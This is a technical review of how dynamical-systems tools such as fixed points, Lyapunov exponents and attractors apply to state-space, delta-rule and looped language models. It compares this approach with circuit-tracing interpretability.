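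Information about the wiring can correct a model too, as it did for the simulated zebrafish in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*. The corrected model also closely followed the true response to a disturbance, while the unconstrained model oscillated and recovered at the wrong rate. Langdon and Engel (2025) take a related approach to trained networks. They fit a small circuit to a network's activity, then compare the circuit's connections with the network's weights projected into the same few dimensions. This comparison provides a check that fitting activity alone does not, but it too requires the weights.

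Fitting several animals or networks reduces errors that differ between them, but not a bias they all share. In the two-unit example, every animal with the same wiring would give a value of *a* near 0.98, and this agreement would make the false memory look more convincing. Combining animals also assumes that they use the same mechanism, but the networks of Kurtkaya and colleagues show that mechanisms can differ even when behaviour matches.

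Running a fitted model for longer can expose some errors without a new experiment. The false model in the two-unit example reproduces the variance of x₁ exactly, but after five time constants its activity has a correlation of 0.91 with its earlier value, compared with 0.04 in the real circuit. This test is less sensitive for a long chain, whose activity does stay correlated for a long time. Watching an artificial network after a trial ends distinguishes slow points from limit cycles. Kurtkaya and colleagues caution that connections in a brain can reorganise quickly around the start and end of a trial, which could make the two mechanisms practically impossible to tell apart.

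## State-space and other recurrent language models

Much of the circuit is hidden in a brain recording. A researcher studying an open language model can read every weight and record every unit, so they don't need to infer the equations by fitting another model. The difficulty is explaining what such a large system computes.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Most are transformers, whose attention layers look back at stored information about earlier tokens. A recurrent layer instead carries a hidden state of fixed size from token to token. In a state-space model this state follows

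h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

where x_t is the layer's input at token t. The matrix A_t determines how much of the old state survives, and B_t determines what the current token adds.

### How the decay factor sets memory length

With one state variable and a constant decay factor a, the update rule is h_t = a h_(t−1) + x_t. An input's contribution shrinks to aᵏ times its original size after k more tokens. It halves after about 7 tokens if a = 0.9, after 69 if a = 0.99 and after 693 if a = 0.999.

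Early state-space models used the same A at every token. In Mamba, a widely used successor, A_t depends on the current input. Each state variable has its own decay factor, exp(−cΔ_t), where c is a positive constant. The layer computes the positive step size Δ_t from the input, so the same variable can hold information through one passage and lose it at a single word. With c = 1, a token that gives Δ_t = 0.001 preserves 99.9% of the variable, while one that gives Δ_t = 5 erases more than 99% of it.

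Other recurrent layers store a table of associations instead of a list of separate variables. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update for Kimi Delta Attention, which one can rearrange as

W_t = W_(t−1) D_t (I − β_t κ_t κ_tᵀ) + β_t v_t κ_tᵀ

The state W is a matrix that returns a value when multiplied by a key. Each token supplies a key κ, a value v and a writing strength β, and the diagonal matrix D contains one decay factor per feature of the key. If κ has length 1 and nothing decays, looking up κ after the update gives (1 − β) times the old value plus β times the new one. With β = 1, the new value replaces the old one, and information stored under keys perpendicular to κ is unchanged. Gated DeltaNet, an older design, uses a single decay factor for the whole matrix. Both updates are linear in the state.

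### Which large models use recurrent layers

Several of the largest open models now consist mostly of recurrent layers. Kimi (2026) describes the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as the first open model of its size class. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, and its November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69. The table gives layer counts from Raschka's *hybrid attention* and *LLM Architecture Gallery* for K3 and other models.

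| Model | Total parameters | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 |
| Ling, 72-layer version | 560 billion | 63 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 45 (Gated DeltaNet) | 15 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 34 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 11 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 40 (Mamba-2) | 8 |

NVIDIA also used the Mamba hybrid design for the 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

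All of these models keep some attention layers, because a fixed-size state cannot store every earlier token separately. Models without any attention are mostly research models and much smaller. Hybrids are still a minority. Of the 23 models that Raschka's gallery lists for October and November 2026, five have recurrent layers of this kind. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes trying hybrids and rejecting them because they responded more slowly to short inputs, though it expects better software to narrow the gap.

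### What linearity rules out

Suppose two copies of a state-space layer start in different states and receive the same inputs. The terms B_t x_t cancel, so the difference between their states follows δ_t = A_t δ_(t−1). In Mamba every decay factor is between 0 and 1, so the difference cannot grow, which rules out sustained chaos inside the layer. The same holds for Kimi Delta Attention if its decay factors and β are between 0 and 1 and its keys have length 1.

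Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) proved in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* that the largest Lyapunov exponent of Mamba and Mamba-2 layers is never positive. They also ran trained models at lower numerical precision, which adds small rounding errors throughout. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mamba's scores changed by an average of 0.10 or 0.48 percentage points, depending on the number format. The scores of Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, changed by 0.13 or 0.41. These results are consistent with the theorem but are weak evidence for it, because Pythia's scores changed by similar amounts even though transformers have no recurrent state in which such errors could compound.

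The theorem concerns a single layer. In a stack of these layers, information passes upward at each token but never back down, so the stack cannot become chaotic on a fixed text either, though the nonlinear steps between layers can amplify a disturbance before it fades. When a model writes text, however, each token it produces becomes its next input, much as a FORCE network receives its own output. A tiny disturbance usually leaves the choice of token unchanged, but it can change which of two nearly equal candidates is chosen, and the texts written with and without the disturbance may then have little in common. Lyapunov exponents describe infinitely small disturbances, so they do not measure this sensitivity.

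Fixed points are also less informative here than in a rate network. If the input x and the decay factor a stay constant, the one-variable rule has a single fixed point at x/(1 − a), which is 10 for x = 1 and a = 0.9. The formula makes a search unnecessary, and there are no saddles or competing attractors. With text, a new token arrives at every step, so the state rarely has time to approach the fixed point for any one token.

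A state-space layer would therefore have to store the three bits of Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop task differently. It could, for example, use one variable per bit. When a pulse arrives, the decay factor for that bit drops to nearly 0 and the layer writes +1 or −1. Otherwise, the decay factor stays near 1 and the layer writes nothing. With a decay factor of 0.999, a stored value shrinks to 37% of its size over 1,000 tokens, but its sign is still readable. Explaining this memory requires explaining how the gates respond to each input, because the state does not move between attractors.

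Linearity makes part of that explanation easier. Applying the update repeatedly from an empty state gives

h_t = Σⱼ (A_t A_(t−1) ⋯ A_(j+1)) Bⱼ xⱼ

Each term is the exact contribution of one earlier token to the current state, but only within the layer. The input xⱼ may already mix information from many tokens, and later layers transform the result nonlinearly.

A hybrid's attention layers store new information for every token, so its full state space gains dimensions as it processes text. A model built on Kimi K3 stores 27 KiB per token, according to Raschka, or about 28 gigabytes for a million tokens. This growth is a further problem for analysis with fixed points and Lyapunov spectra, which normally describe a state space of constant size.

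### Tracking changes that depend on order

Some tasks require a model to track a situation that changes step by step. Suppose a text describes a long series of swaps among five balls in a row. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves the ball in position 1 to position 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 2. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, and diagonal matrices have the same product in any order, so they cannot represent the swaps directly.

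This observation alone doesn't prove that a stack of layers must fail, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a proof that depends on a widely held conjecture. Circuits of fixed depth can simulate a state-space model with a fixed number of layers if A is diagonal or does not depend on the input. If the conjecture is true, these circuits cannot track arbitrarily long series of swaps among five objects, so neither can those state-space models. Transformers have the same limitation. A simple nonlinear recurrent network can track the swaps with one layer, and one learned to do so in the paper's experiments. The transformers and the two state-space models tested did not learn the task with a fixed number of layers.

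The limitation comes from the form of A rather than from linearity in the state. Merrill and colleagues found that one linear layer could learn the task if A was a full matrix that depended on the input. Multiplying full matrices takes a lot of computation, so *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) proposes matrices whose entries are mostly zero. The delta-rule update is another alternative to full matrices. Its matrix, I − βκκᵀ, swaps two coordinates exactly when β = 2 and κ = (1, −1)/√2. If β is limited to between 0 and 1, the matrix can only shrink the state along κ.

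Tracking a light switch that some tokens flip is easier. One variable is enough if its decay factor can be −1 for a flip and 1 otherwise, but Mamba's factors are always positive. *Mamba-3* (2026) allows complex-valued factors, which include −1, and *Complex KDA* (2026) studies a complex version of Kimi Delta Attention. Complex diagonal matrices still give the same product in any order, so complex factors alone cannot represent the swaps, whose order matters.

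Swaps and sign flips preserve the size of the state, so their Lyapunov exponents are zero. A linear layer that shrinks every difference at a steady rate eventually loses the starting order of the balls. A nonlinear network can avoid this conflict between stability and memory. In the flip-flop network, each of the eight memories attracts nearby states, so small errors die out while the memory persists.

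### Stability makes nonlinear networks trainable in parallel

Developers moved away from nonlinear recurrent networks largely because they were slow to train. These networks have to compute their states one after another, while modern processors work best on many calculations at once. A linear recurrence avoids this problem because a processor can multiply its matrices in pairs, in parallel, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. A sequence of about a million tokens then takes 20 rounds of multiplication.

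Newton's method allows a nonlinear recurrence to be computed in parallel also. The algorithm guesses all the states at once, replaces the network with its linear approximation around that guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence in parallel, and repeats from the improved guess. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train two kinds of nonlinear recurrent language model with 7 billion parameters. The models predicted text about as well as transformers and Mamba-2 models of similar size. Three iterations were enough in every case, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step calculation.

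Whether a few iterations are enough depends on the largest Lyapunov exponent, as Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*. The algorithm reduces the total mismatch between each state and the one that the network's rule would produce from the previous state. Suppose the exponent is 0.05 per step, and the guess has an error of 10⁻¹² in its first state but follows the rule exactly from there. The total mismatch is tiny, but over 1,000 steps the error would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ if nothing limited it. The mismatch that the algorithm is reducing therefore barely reflects the errors in the later states. If the exponent is negative, the early error dies out, and under certain regularity conditions the computing time grows only as the square of the logarithm of the sequence length.

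Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on random networks like those of Engelken and colleagues and found that the number of iterations rose sharply where the exponent crossed zero. The parallel method was about ten times faster than the sequential one for stable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones. For the chaotic Lorenz system, it needed 30,000 iterations to calculate 30,000 states, as many steps as the sequential method takes. A related system, continually corrected by partial measurements of the Lorenz system, had an exponent of −6.28 and needed only three iterations.

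The size of a positive exponent did not reliably predict the number of iterations. One chaotic system with an exponent of 0.02 needed 697 iterations, while another with an exponent of 0.01 needed 29,288. Local instability did not prevent fast convergence if the average exponent was negative. For example, the method converged quickly for a particle that moved between two wells, even though the particle's motion was unstable in the region between them. A network can therefore switch between stored states and still be suitable for parallel training.

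*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to these methods, uses the same criterion, which gives developers a practical reason to avoid chaos besides the exploding gradients it causes. Gonzalez and colleagues note that ParaRNN limits the size of its weights, which keeps the network stable. Danieli and colleagues also simplified the networks' Jacobians, because multiplying full ones would take too much computation. This restricts how units in a layer affect one another over time, which is the kind of interaction that produces chaos in the 1988 network.

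Gonzalez and colleagues suggest interpreting a stable nonlinear network as a stack of linear systems joined by nonlinearities, with the number of systems growing as the logarithm of the text's length. This gives far fewer systems than one linear map per token. However, each system approximates the network around a guess for a particular text, so a new text gives new matrices. The interpretation also doesn't reduce the number of dimensions in the state.

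### Line attractors in sentiment networks

Fixed-point analysis has explained how recurrent networks perform a language task, though the networks were much smaller. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan et al., 2019) studied networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The networks' fixed points formed an approximate line attractor, and the state's position along it kept a running total of the evidence. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along this line.

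*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) extended the analysis to words that change the meaning of others. In its artificial task, "extremely" strengthens only the next word, while "not" reverses the meaning of words in the next four steps. At fixed points along the line, one eigenvalue was very close to 1, which preserves the running total. Other eigenvalues corresponded to temporary effects, which faded after one step for "extremely" and more slowly for "not".

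A state-space layer has the running total built in, since a variable with a decay factor near 1 adds up its inputs. This does not explain how the layer assigns the right input to each word. To count "good" as negative after "not", the layer needs information about the earlier word, which could come from a lower layer.

The line attractor also does not extend easily to predicting the next token. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that the attractors for a choice among N categories form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, so treating each as a category would require 163,839 dimensions. A language model presumably organises its predictions in fewer dimensions, but the sentiment networks do not show how.

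### Interpreting Mamba and its hybrids

Research on larger recurrent models has mostly adapted methods from transformers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts attention knockout, which blocks the flow of information between chosen tokens to see whether the model can still recall a fact. It finds that Mamba shares some patterns with transformers but differs in others. The adaptation is natural because Mamba's state is a sum over earlier tokens, so deleting one term removes one token's direct contribution. Knockout tests cause and effect but does not explain how the state combines the remaining contributions.

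*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) applies causal tests to a feature of Mamba-2 that it calls the state sink, and finds that the responsible components can be located in more than one way. A proposed circuit can therefore pass a causal test without being the only correct explanation. In hybrid models, researchers also have to separate the roles of the attention and recurrent layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) associates attention with recall and recurrence with control.

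A few studies base their analysis on the recurrence itself. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) borrows the concept of controllability from control theory, where it describes which states an input can reach. This can show how strongly a token can influence the state, but not whether the model's answer depends on that influence.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) combines the two approaches. It identifies small sets of directions that act as bottlenecks in Mamba's activity, then changes the activity there to steer the model. It also uses measures of the recurrent dynamics to design a more stable variant, Stable-Mamba. Both the steered and the redesigned models outperformed the originals. The steering results are evidence that the chosen directions affect performance. The redesign is weaker evidence about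 the dynamics because the study did not test its several changes separately.

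## Looped language models that iterate a hidden state

A looped language model applies the same block of transformer layers to a hidden state several times before predicting the next token. The text stays constant during these iterations, whereas a state-space layer receives a new token at every step. Looping gives a model more computation without adding weights.

The prompt can reach the loop in two ways, which Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call re-reading and carrying. In a re-read loop, the hidden state h starts as random numbers, and the block receives the embedded prompt e at every iteration (engineers call this input injection). In a carry loop, e is the starting state and the block receives nothing else:

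re-read loop: h_(t+1) = F(h_t, e), with h_0 random
carry loop: h_(t+1) = F(h_t), with h_0 = e

In both designs, F and e stay the same throughout the loop, so for a given prompt the model is an autonomous dynamical system, one whose rule doesn't change over time. Researchers can therefore look for fixed points directly, without freezing part of the system as Hannagan had to do for the Continuous Thought Machine.

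Huginn, a re-read model with 3.5 billion parameters, has a hidden state of 5,280 numbers per token, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives a state space of 528,000 dimensions. But each token's update depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the Jacobian is block triangular and its eigenvalues are those of the diagonal blocks for individual tokens. Once the earlier tokens have settled, one can analyse the next token's stability separately.

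### A fixed point for every layer

The looped block usually contains several layers. In a one-variable example with two layers, the first layer computes 0.5x + 3 and the second subtracts 1. A full pass then computes 0.5x + 2, which has a fixed point at 4. At that point the state still moves from 4 to 5 and back within each pass, but each layer's output is the same on every pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) calls this a cyclic fixed point and proves that if the whole block reaches a fixed point, so does the output of every layer in it.

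They looked for such fixed points in four models: Ouro (1.4 billion parameters), Huginn, Parcae (0.77 billion) and a Llama model retrofitted with a loop (1 billion). They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 math word problems and measured how far each layer's output was from its value in the last loop. Huginn, Parcae and the Llama model approached that value quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. The distance is zero at loop 128 by definition, so the evidence for fixed points is how quickly it shrinks before then.

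The tokens of a prompt converge after different numbers of loops. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, count a token in Huginn as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per loop. Later tokens can converge before earlier ones, and a token's position has a correlation of only 0.14 with the number of loops it needs to converge.

These fixed points explain less than those of the flip-flop network, which are the same on every trial. A looped model applies a different rule F(·, e) for every prompt and ends at a different point. An explanation of the model must therefore mostly describe how the prompt determines the endpoint, as it did for the Continuous Thought Machine.

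Ouro is a carry loop trained with exactly four iterations, and its performance depends on when the loop stops. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the 1.4-billion-parameter version for six iterations, its accuracy at predicting the next token of the prompt fell from 0.605 after the fourth to 0.580 after the sixth. Ouro's output comes from a state that is still changing, as does the early readout of a chaotic reservoir.

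### Why some loops settle

For models that don't normalise the hidden state itself, Blayney and colleagues write one pass as

h_(t+1) = Ah_t + Be + R(h_t, e)

where R contains everything nonlinear. If R were absent, the state would converge only if the spectral radius of A were below 1. Without input injection, A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. With injection, A is part of a learned matrix that starts out random, so the circular law applies. A common way of choosing the starting weights gives a spectral radius of about 0.82. After training, the values were 0.48 for the retrofitted Llama and 0.45 and 0.52 for two similar models. Blayney and colleagues also report 0.24 for Huginn, but Huginn normalises its hidden state, so the equation doesn't describe it.

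A spectral radius below 1 for A is neither sufficient nor necessary for the whole loop to converge to zero, because the nonlinear part also affects convergence. The rule x → 0.5x + 2 tanh x has a linear coefficient of only 0.5, but its slope at zero is 2.5, so states near zero move away from it. The rule x → x − 0.5 tanh x has a linear coefficient of 1, yet every state converges to zero.

The same happens in trained networks. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained tiny networks to make and remember a decision, with the spectral radius of the linear part fixed at 0.90. All reached perfect accuracy, but their dynamics depended strongly on their random starting weights. In some, strong enough opposing evidence made the fixed point for the wrong decision collide with a saddle and disappear. In another, that fixed point survived but became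 unstable, and nearby states circled it about once every 42 iterations.

Input injection still helps. Blayney and colleagues compared untrained 12-layer models with and without it. Every model without injection was unstable, and most models with it were stable, though Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers was unstable with or without it. Separately, they trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single number, ρ, replaced A. With ρ = 1, the hidden state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the trained number of loops, while both remained stable with ρ = 0.25. These versions differed in little else, so they are better evidence that the linear part matters than a comparison between Ouro and Huginn, which also differ in data, size and training.

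Injection alone doesn't guarantee useful fixed points. Huang and colleagues trained models of Huginn's design, with injection, for exactly five loops. When the gradient passed through all five loops during training, running the model for 64 loops raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by over 25%. When the gradient passed through only the last two, perplexity rose by at most 2%. Limiting the gradient to two loops probably prevents the model from learning a five-step routine in which early loops prepare for particular later ones.

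A model can also settle at a state that gives a wrong answer. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to add four-digit numbers. Normalising only the input to each update let the hidden state grow until accuracy collapsed. Normalising the hidden state itself kept it bounded, but extra loops took it to states that gave poor answers. They then trained models with a random number of loops and a penalty on the spectral radius of the full Jacobian. On mathematical word problems, Ouro's performance after eight loops was 20.47% below its peak, compared with 8.26% for the version trained this way.

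Some developers now design looped models to reach a fixed point. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) replaces a set number of iterations with a solver that stops once another pass would barely change the state. According to Huang and colleagues, whether looped language models should learn fixed points is contested, since other developers use a small, fixed number of loops.

### Orbits and drifts

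Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), who built Huginn, found in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* that the model's hidden state converges for many tokens, but for others it follows an orbit or keeps sliding in one direction. They suggested that the model uses these movements for arithmetic and complicated deliberation.

Blayney and colleagues classified every token in a test set of word problems and found that only about 0.02% failed to reach a fixed point in Huginn. The share rose to 0.14% when they added the long description of the assistant's character that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of orbits. Replacing that description with meaningless padding of the same length gave 0.05%, so length explains only part of the increase. In the retrofitted Llama, the share rounded to zero with every prompt.

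Blayney and colleagues count a token as settled if its state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state in 90% of the loops. They chose these thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages they report depend on them. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so a small orbit would count as a fixed point. The result shows that large orbits are rare, but small ones could be more common.

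An orbit could be part of the computation or just a slow way of settling. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested this in two small puzzle solvers, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM, 7 million parameters) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (27 million). Near a solution, they split the state into its slowest oscillating component, u, and the rest, v:

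u_(t+1) = Su_t
v_(t+1) = Av_t + Bu_t

Suppose that at each step u flips sign and keeps 98% of its size, while v would halve on its own. Without u, v would shrink to 1% of its starting value within seven steps. But u keeps disturbing v, so v ends up shrinking by only 2% per step and takes about 228 steps to shrink that much.

To test this account, Park and Rusch removed u once the state was near a solution, then let the original network continue. FPRM settled sooner, by about the amount the equations predicted, and gave the same answer, so the oscillation at this stage only delayed convergence. But suppressing the alternating motion before the answer had stabilised made FPRM perform worse. The network therefore needs something in the early motion, although the experiment doesn't show that the oscillation itself does the computing. Nobody has yet shown that Huginn's rare orbits do the computing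 either.

### Mapping how long a puzzle takes

A model that reaches the same endpoint from every starting state can still take much longer from some states than from others. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, mapped these times for models that solve Sudoku puzzles, mazes, visual puzzles and Countdown arithmetic problems. They kept the model and the puzzle fixed, started the loop from each state in a 200-by-200 grid on a random plane in the state space, and recorded how many iterations passed before the decoded answer stopped changing.

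The maps were fairly smooth on easy puzzles but intricate on hard ones, with starting states that converged quickly and slowly close together. Lai and colleagues measured this intricacy with basin entropy. They divided each map into small boxes, calculated −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ for each box, where pᵢ is the share of its states with a given convergence time, and averaged the results. The entropy is zero for a box where every state takes ten loops and ln 2, or about 0.69, for one split evenly between ten and forty loops. Across hundreds of maps for each combination of model and task, basin entropy rose strongly with the average number of loops.

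Part of this correlation is built into the measure. If every state takes between one and three loops, a box cannot score above ln 3 (about 1.1), but if a puzzle takes up to 100 loops, a box can score as high as 4.6. The maps are better evidence of complexity, especially when magnified. Some models' maps still showed fine structure at smaller scales, as a fractal should. Other models produced "slim fractals", whose structure fades with magnification, so a small enough change to the starting state usually makes no difference.

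Lai and colleagues attribute the maps to transient chaos, in which nearby trajectories separate for a while before they all converge. They excluded maps in which fewer than 90% of the starting states reached the model's final answer, so the remaining maps don't show lasting chaos. The separation comes from saddles, which can send one of two neighbouring trajectories on a much longer route to the solution.

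These saddles have a readable meaning, unlike the exponentially many saddles of a random network. Lai and colleagues decoded the state where a slow trajectory lingered and found a nearly correct answer. In Sudoku it was a grid with a repeated digit, and in a maze it was a path into a dead end. This comes close to the symbolic description that Stubenrauch and colleagues proposed for chaotic networks, with attempted solutions as the symbols.

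The evidence for saddles in the puzzle solvers is indirect, based on where trajectories linger and where neighbouring ones separate. A slow region without a fixed point could produce both effects. Lai and colleagues also report that neighbouring trajectories separate more when the model switches between answers more often, but they measured separation using decoded answers, so some association is expected. Minimising the speed near these states, using Sussillo and Barak's method, would show whether there are true saddles there.

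### Learning to solve equations modulo 3

A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence. Lai and colleagues trained a looped transformer to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 3. Each unknown is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 candidate solutions.

Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them at wrong solutions. Trajectories moved smoothly to a nearby fixed point and stopped there. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong solutions lost their stability and became saddles, and trajectories began to reach the correct answer. At the same time, basin entropy rose abruptly and unstable directions appeared in the Jacobian. The model could now leave a wrong answer, but it could spend a long time near it first.

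Lai and colleagues then separated unknowns that direct substitution can solve from those that need several steps of elimination. For example, working modulo 3, if x = 2 and x + y = 1, substitution gives y = 2. But if u + v = 0 and u + 2v = 1, neither equation gives a value by itself. Subtracting the first from the second gives v = 1, and then u = 2. Finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small perturbations grow over a limited stretch of the trajectory, were positive only for unknowns that needed elimination.

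This result links instability to a specific part of a computation, which a full Lyapunov spectrum of a random network cannot do. It doesn't identify the algorithm, because several methods of elimination or trial and error could make the same unknowns unstable.

### Whether harder problems change the dynamics

Lai and colleagues conclude that slow reasoning is an inevitable consequence of hard problems. But Olszowiec and colleagues found that difficulty had almost no effect in eight looped language models with roughly 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. They gave the models mathematics problems at five difficulty levels and counted how often the most likely next token changed during the loop. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the average number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08, and the share of tokens whose states settled differed by less than 3 percentage points. This held for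 both carry and re-read loops.

In most of these models, later iterations change few of the answer tokens. In six of the eight, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had their final value after one iteration. In LoopUS, a carry model, 96% had theirs by the second iteration. Only in Huginn did tokens settle gradually, with 90% reaching their final value after 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations.

The two studies measure difficulty in different units. A Sudoku solver has to produce the whole grid in one run of the loop, whereas a language model runs the loop again for each token and can spread a hard problem over hundreds of them. Most of those tokens may be easy to produce given the earlier ones. If four tokens in a 300-token solution each changed five more times, the average number of changes per token would rise by only 0.07, which is within the range that Olszowiec and colleagues observed.

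The models also differ in size and training. Most of the evidence for fractal maps comes from solvers with a few million parameters, each trained on a narrow type of puzzle. Lai and colleagues tested only one language model, a 140-million-parameter Parcae that they had fine-tuned on Countdown problems, using a smaller step per loop than in the original. Smaller steps can lengthen the path to an answer. Olszowiec and colleagues tested a 1.3-billion-parameter Parcae, which was one of the models whose predictions for most tokens were settled in the first iteration. There is therefore good evidence for fractal convergence times in small puzzle solvers, but no comparable evidence for billion-parameter models writing ordinary text.

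Even in small networks, the effect of difficulty depends on the dynamics that training produced. In some of Kim's networks, a fixed point disappears when the evidence passes a threshold. The time these networks take to leave the wrong decision scales as 1/√ε, where ε is how far the evidence exceeds that threshold, so a problem four times closer to it takes twice as long. Kim found no such law in the network whose states circled an unstable point, although it had the same architecture and accuracy.

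Huginn provides some evidence that difficulty can matter in a larger model. On arithmetic problems, its most likely token changed an average of 1.3 times with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers. Arithmetic leaves less room to spread the work over many tokens, so the loop may have to do more of it. One could test this by mapping convergence times for the first digit of a sum, which can depend on every carry to its right.

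## Whether dynamical analysis scales better than circuit analysis

Fixed points explain how a small network remembers three bits, and researchers have also found them in looped language models with over a billion parameters. But finding fixed points in a large model doesn't mean that they explain it. To explain a network, one has to find the parts of the explanation, write a description short enough for a person to use, and check the description against the network. Each of these steps can take more work as the network grows. For the flip-flop network, Sussillo and Barak searched for fixed points, described the memories and saddles, and tested their account with pulses of varying strength.

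Circuit analysis, a common way to study language models, breaks a network into components and traces how they affect one another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into decomposition, description and validation, which correspond to the same three kinds of effort.

### The cost of tracing circuits

Individual neurons make poor components for circuit analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse dictionary, to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list. The dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes. Sharkey and colleagues report that nobody knows whether dictionaries need more or less computing power relative to the model as models grow. Dictionaries also lose accuracy. When researchers inserted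 one with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but one large enough to have a feature for every data point would not explain anything.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) built circuits from such features. The researchers replaced the parts of a language model that process each token separately with up to 30 million features. In an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%, so easy tokens did not inflate the score.

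For a single prompt, researchers then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly active features and whose edges show how strongly one feature affects another. About a hundred features are active per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning makes the graph readable but discards part of the explanation. A graph's completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for. For one prompt, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27.

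A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows an intermediate step for Texas. Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento", which is good evidence for that step. But the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even those graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This success rate dates from March 2025 and comes from prompts that were not a random sample, so it is only a rough guide to what circuit analysis can cover.

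A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand one graph. At 90 minutes each, the graphs for 1,000 prompts would take 1,500 hours, and the results would not easily combine into one description. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but no feature was active in all twelve.

Researchers check a circuit by changing some features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. One layer after such a change, the replacement model and the original responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences compounded over later layers. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they cannot explain why the model attends to one token and not another. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how the model identified 1945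 as the right year. Explaining attention would require considering feature pairs, and two tokens with 100 active features each have 10,000 pairs. In addition, more than one circuit can pass a causal test, as with Mamba-2's state sink.

### Collective variables and shared parts

A dynamical explanation uses collective variables, such as the position along a line attractor. A network of 10,000 units can have the same line attractor as a network of 100, so the number of variables need not grow with the number of units. Neuroscientists call such explanations "Hopfieldian" and those based on single neurons "Sherringtonian". A 2023 CCN conference session, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, was about combining the two. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* gives the usual justification for Hopfieldian explanations, which is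 that low-dimensional attracting structures can explain a computation even when the responses of single neurons are uninterpretable.

Chaotic random networks are a counterexample, since their attractor dimension grows in proportion to N. The argument therefore depends on what training does to a network, and the best evidence comes from networks trained on several tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on up to 15 tasks. Two of the tasks required the network to remember a direction, then respond in that direction in one task and in the opposite direction in the other. While the network received the direction, it had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. Changing the task instruction moved the unstable point, which sent the state to a different stable point.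 After that, both tasks used the same ring attractor to hold the response.

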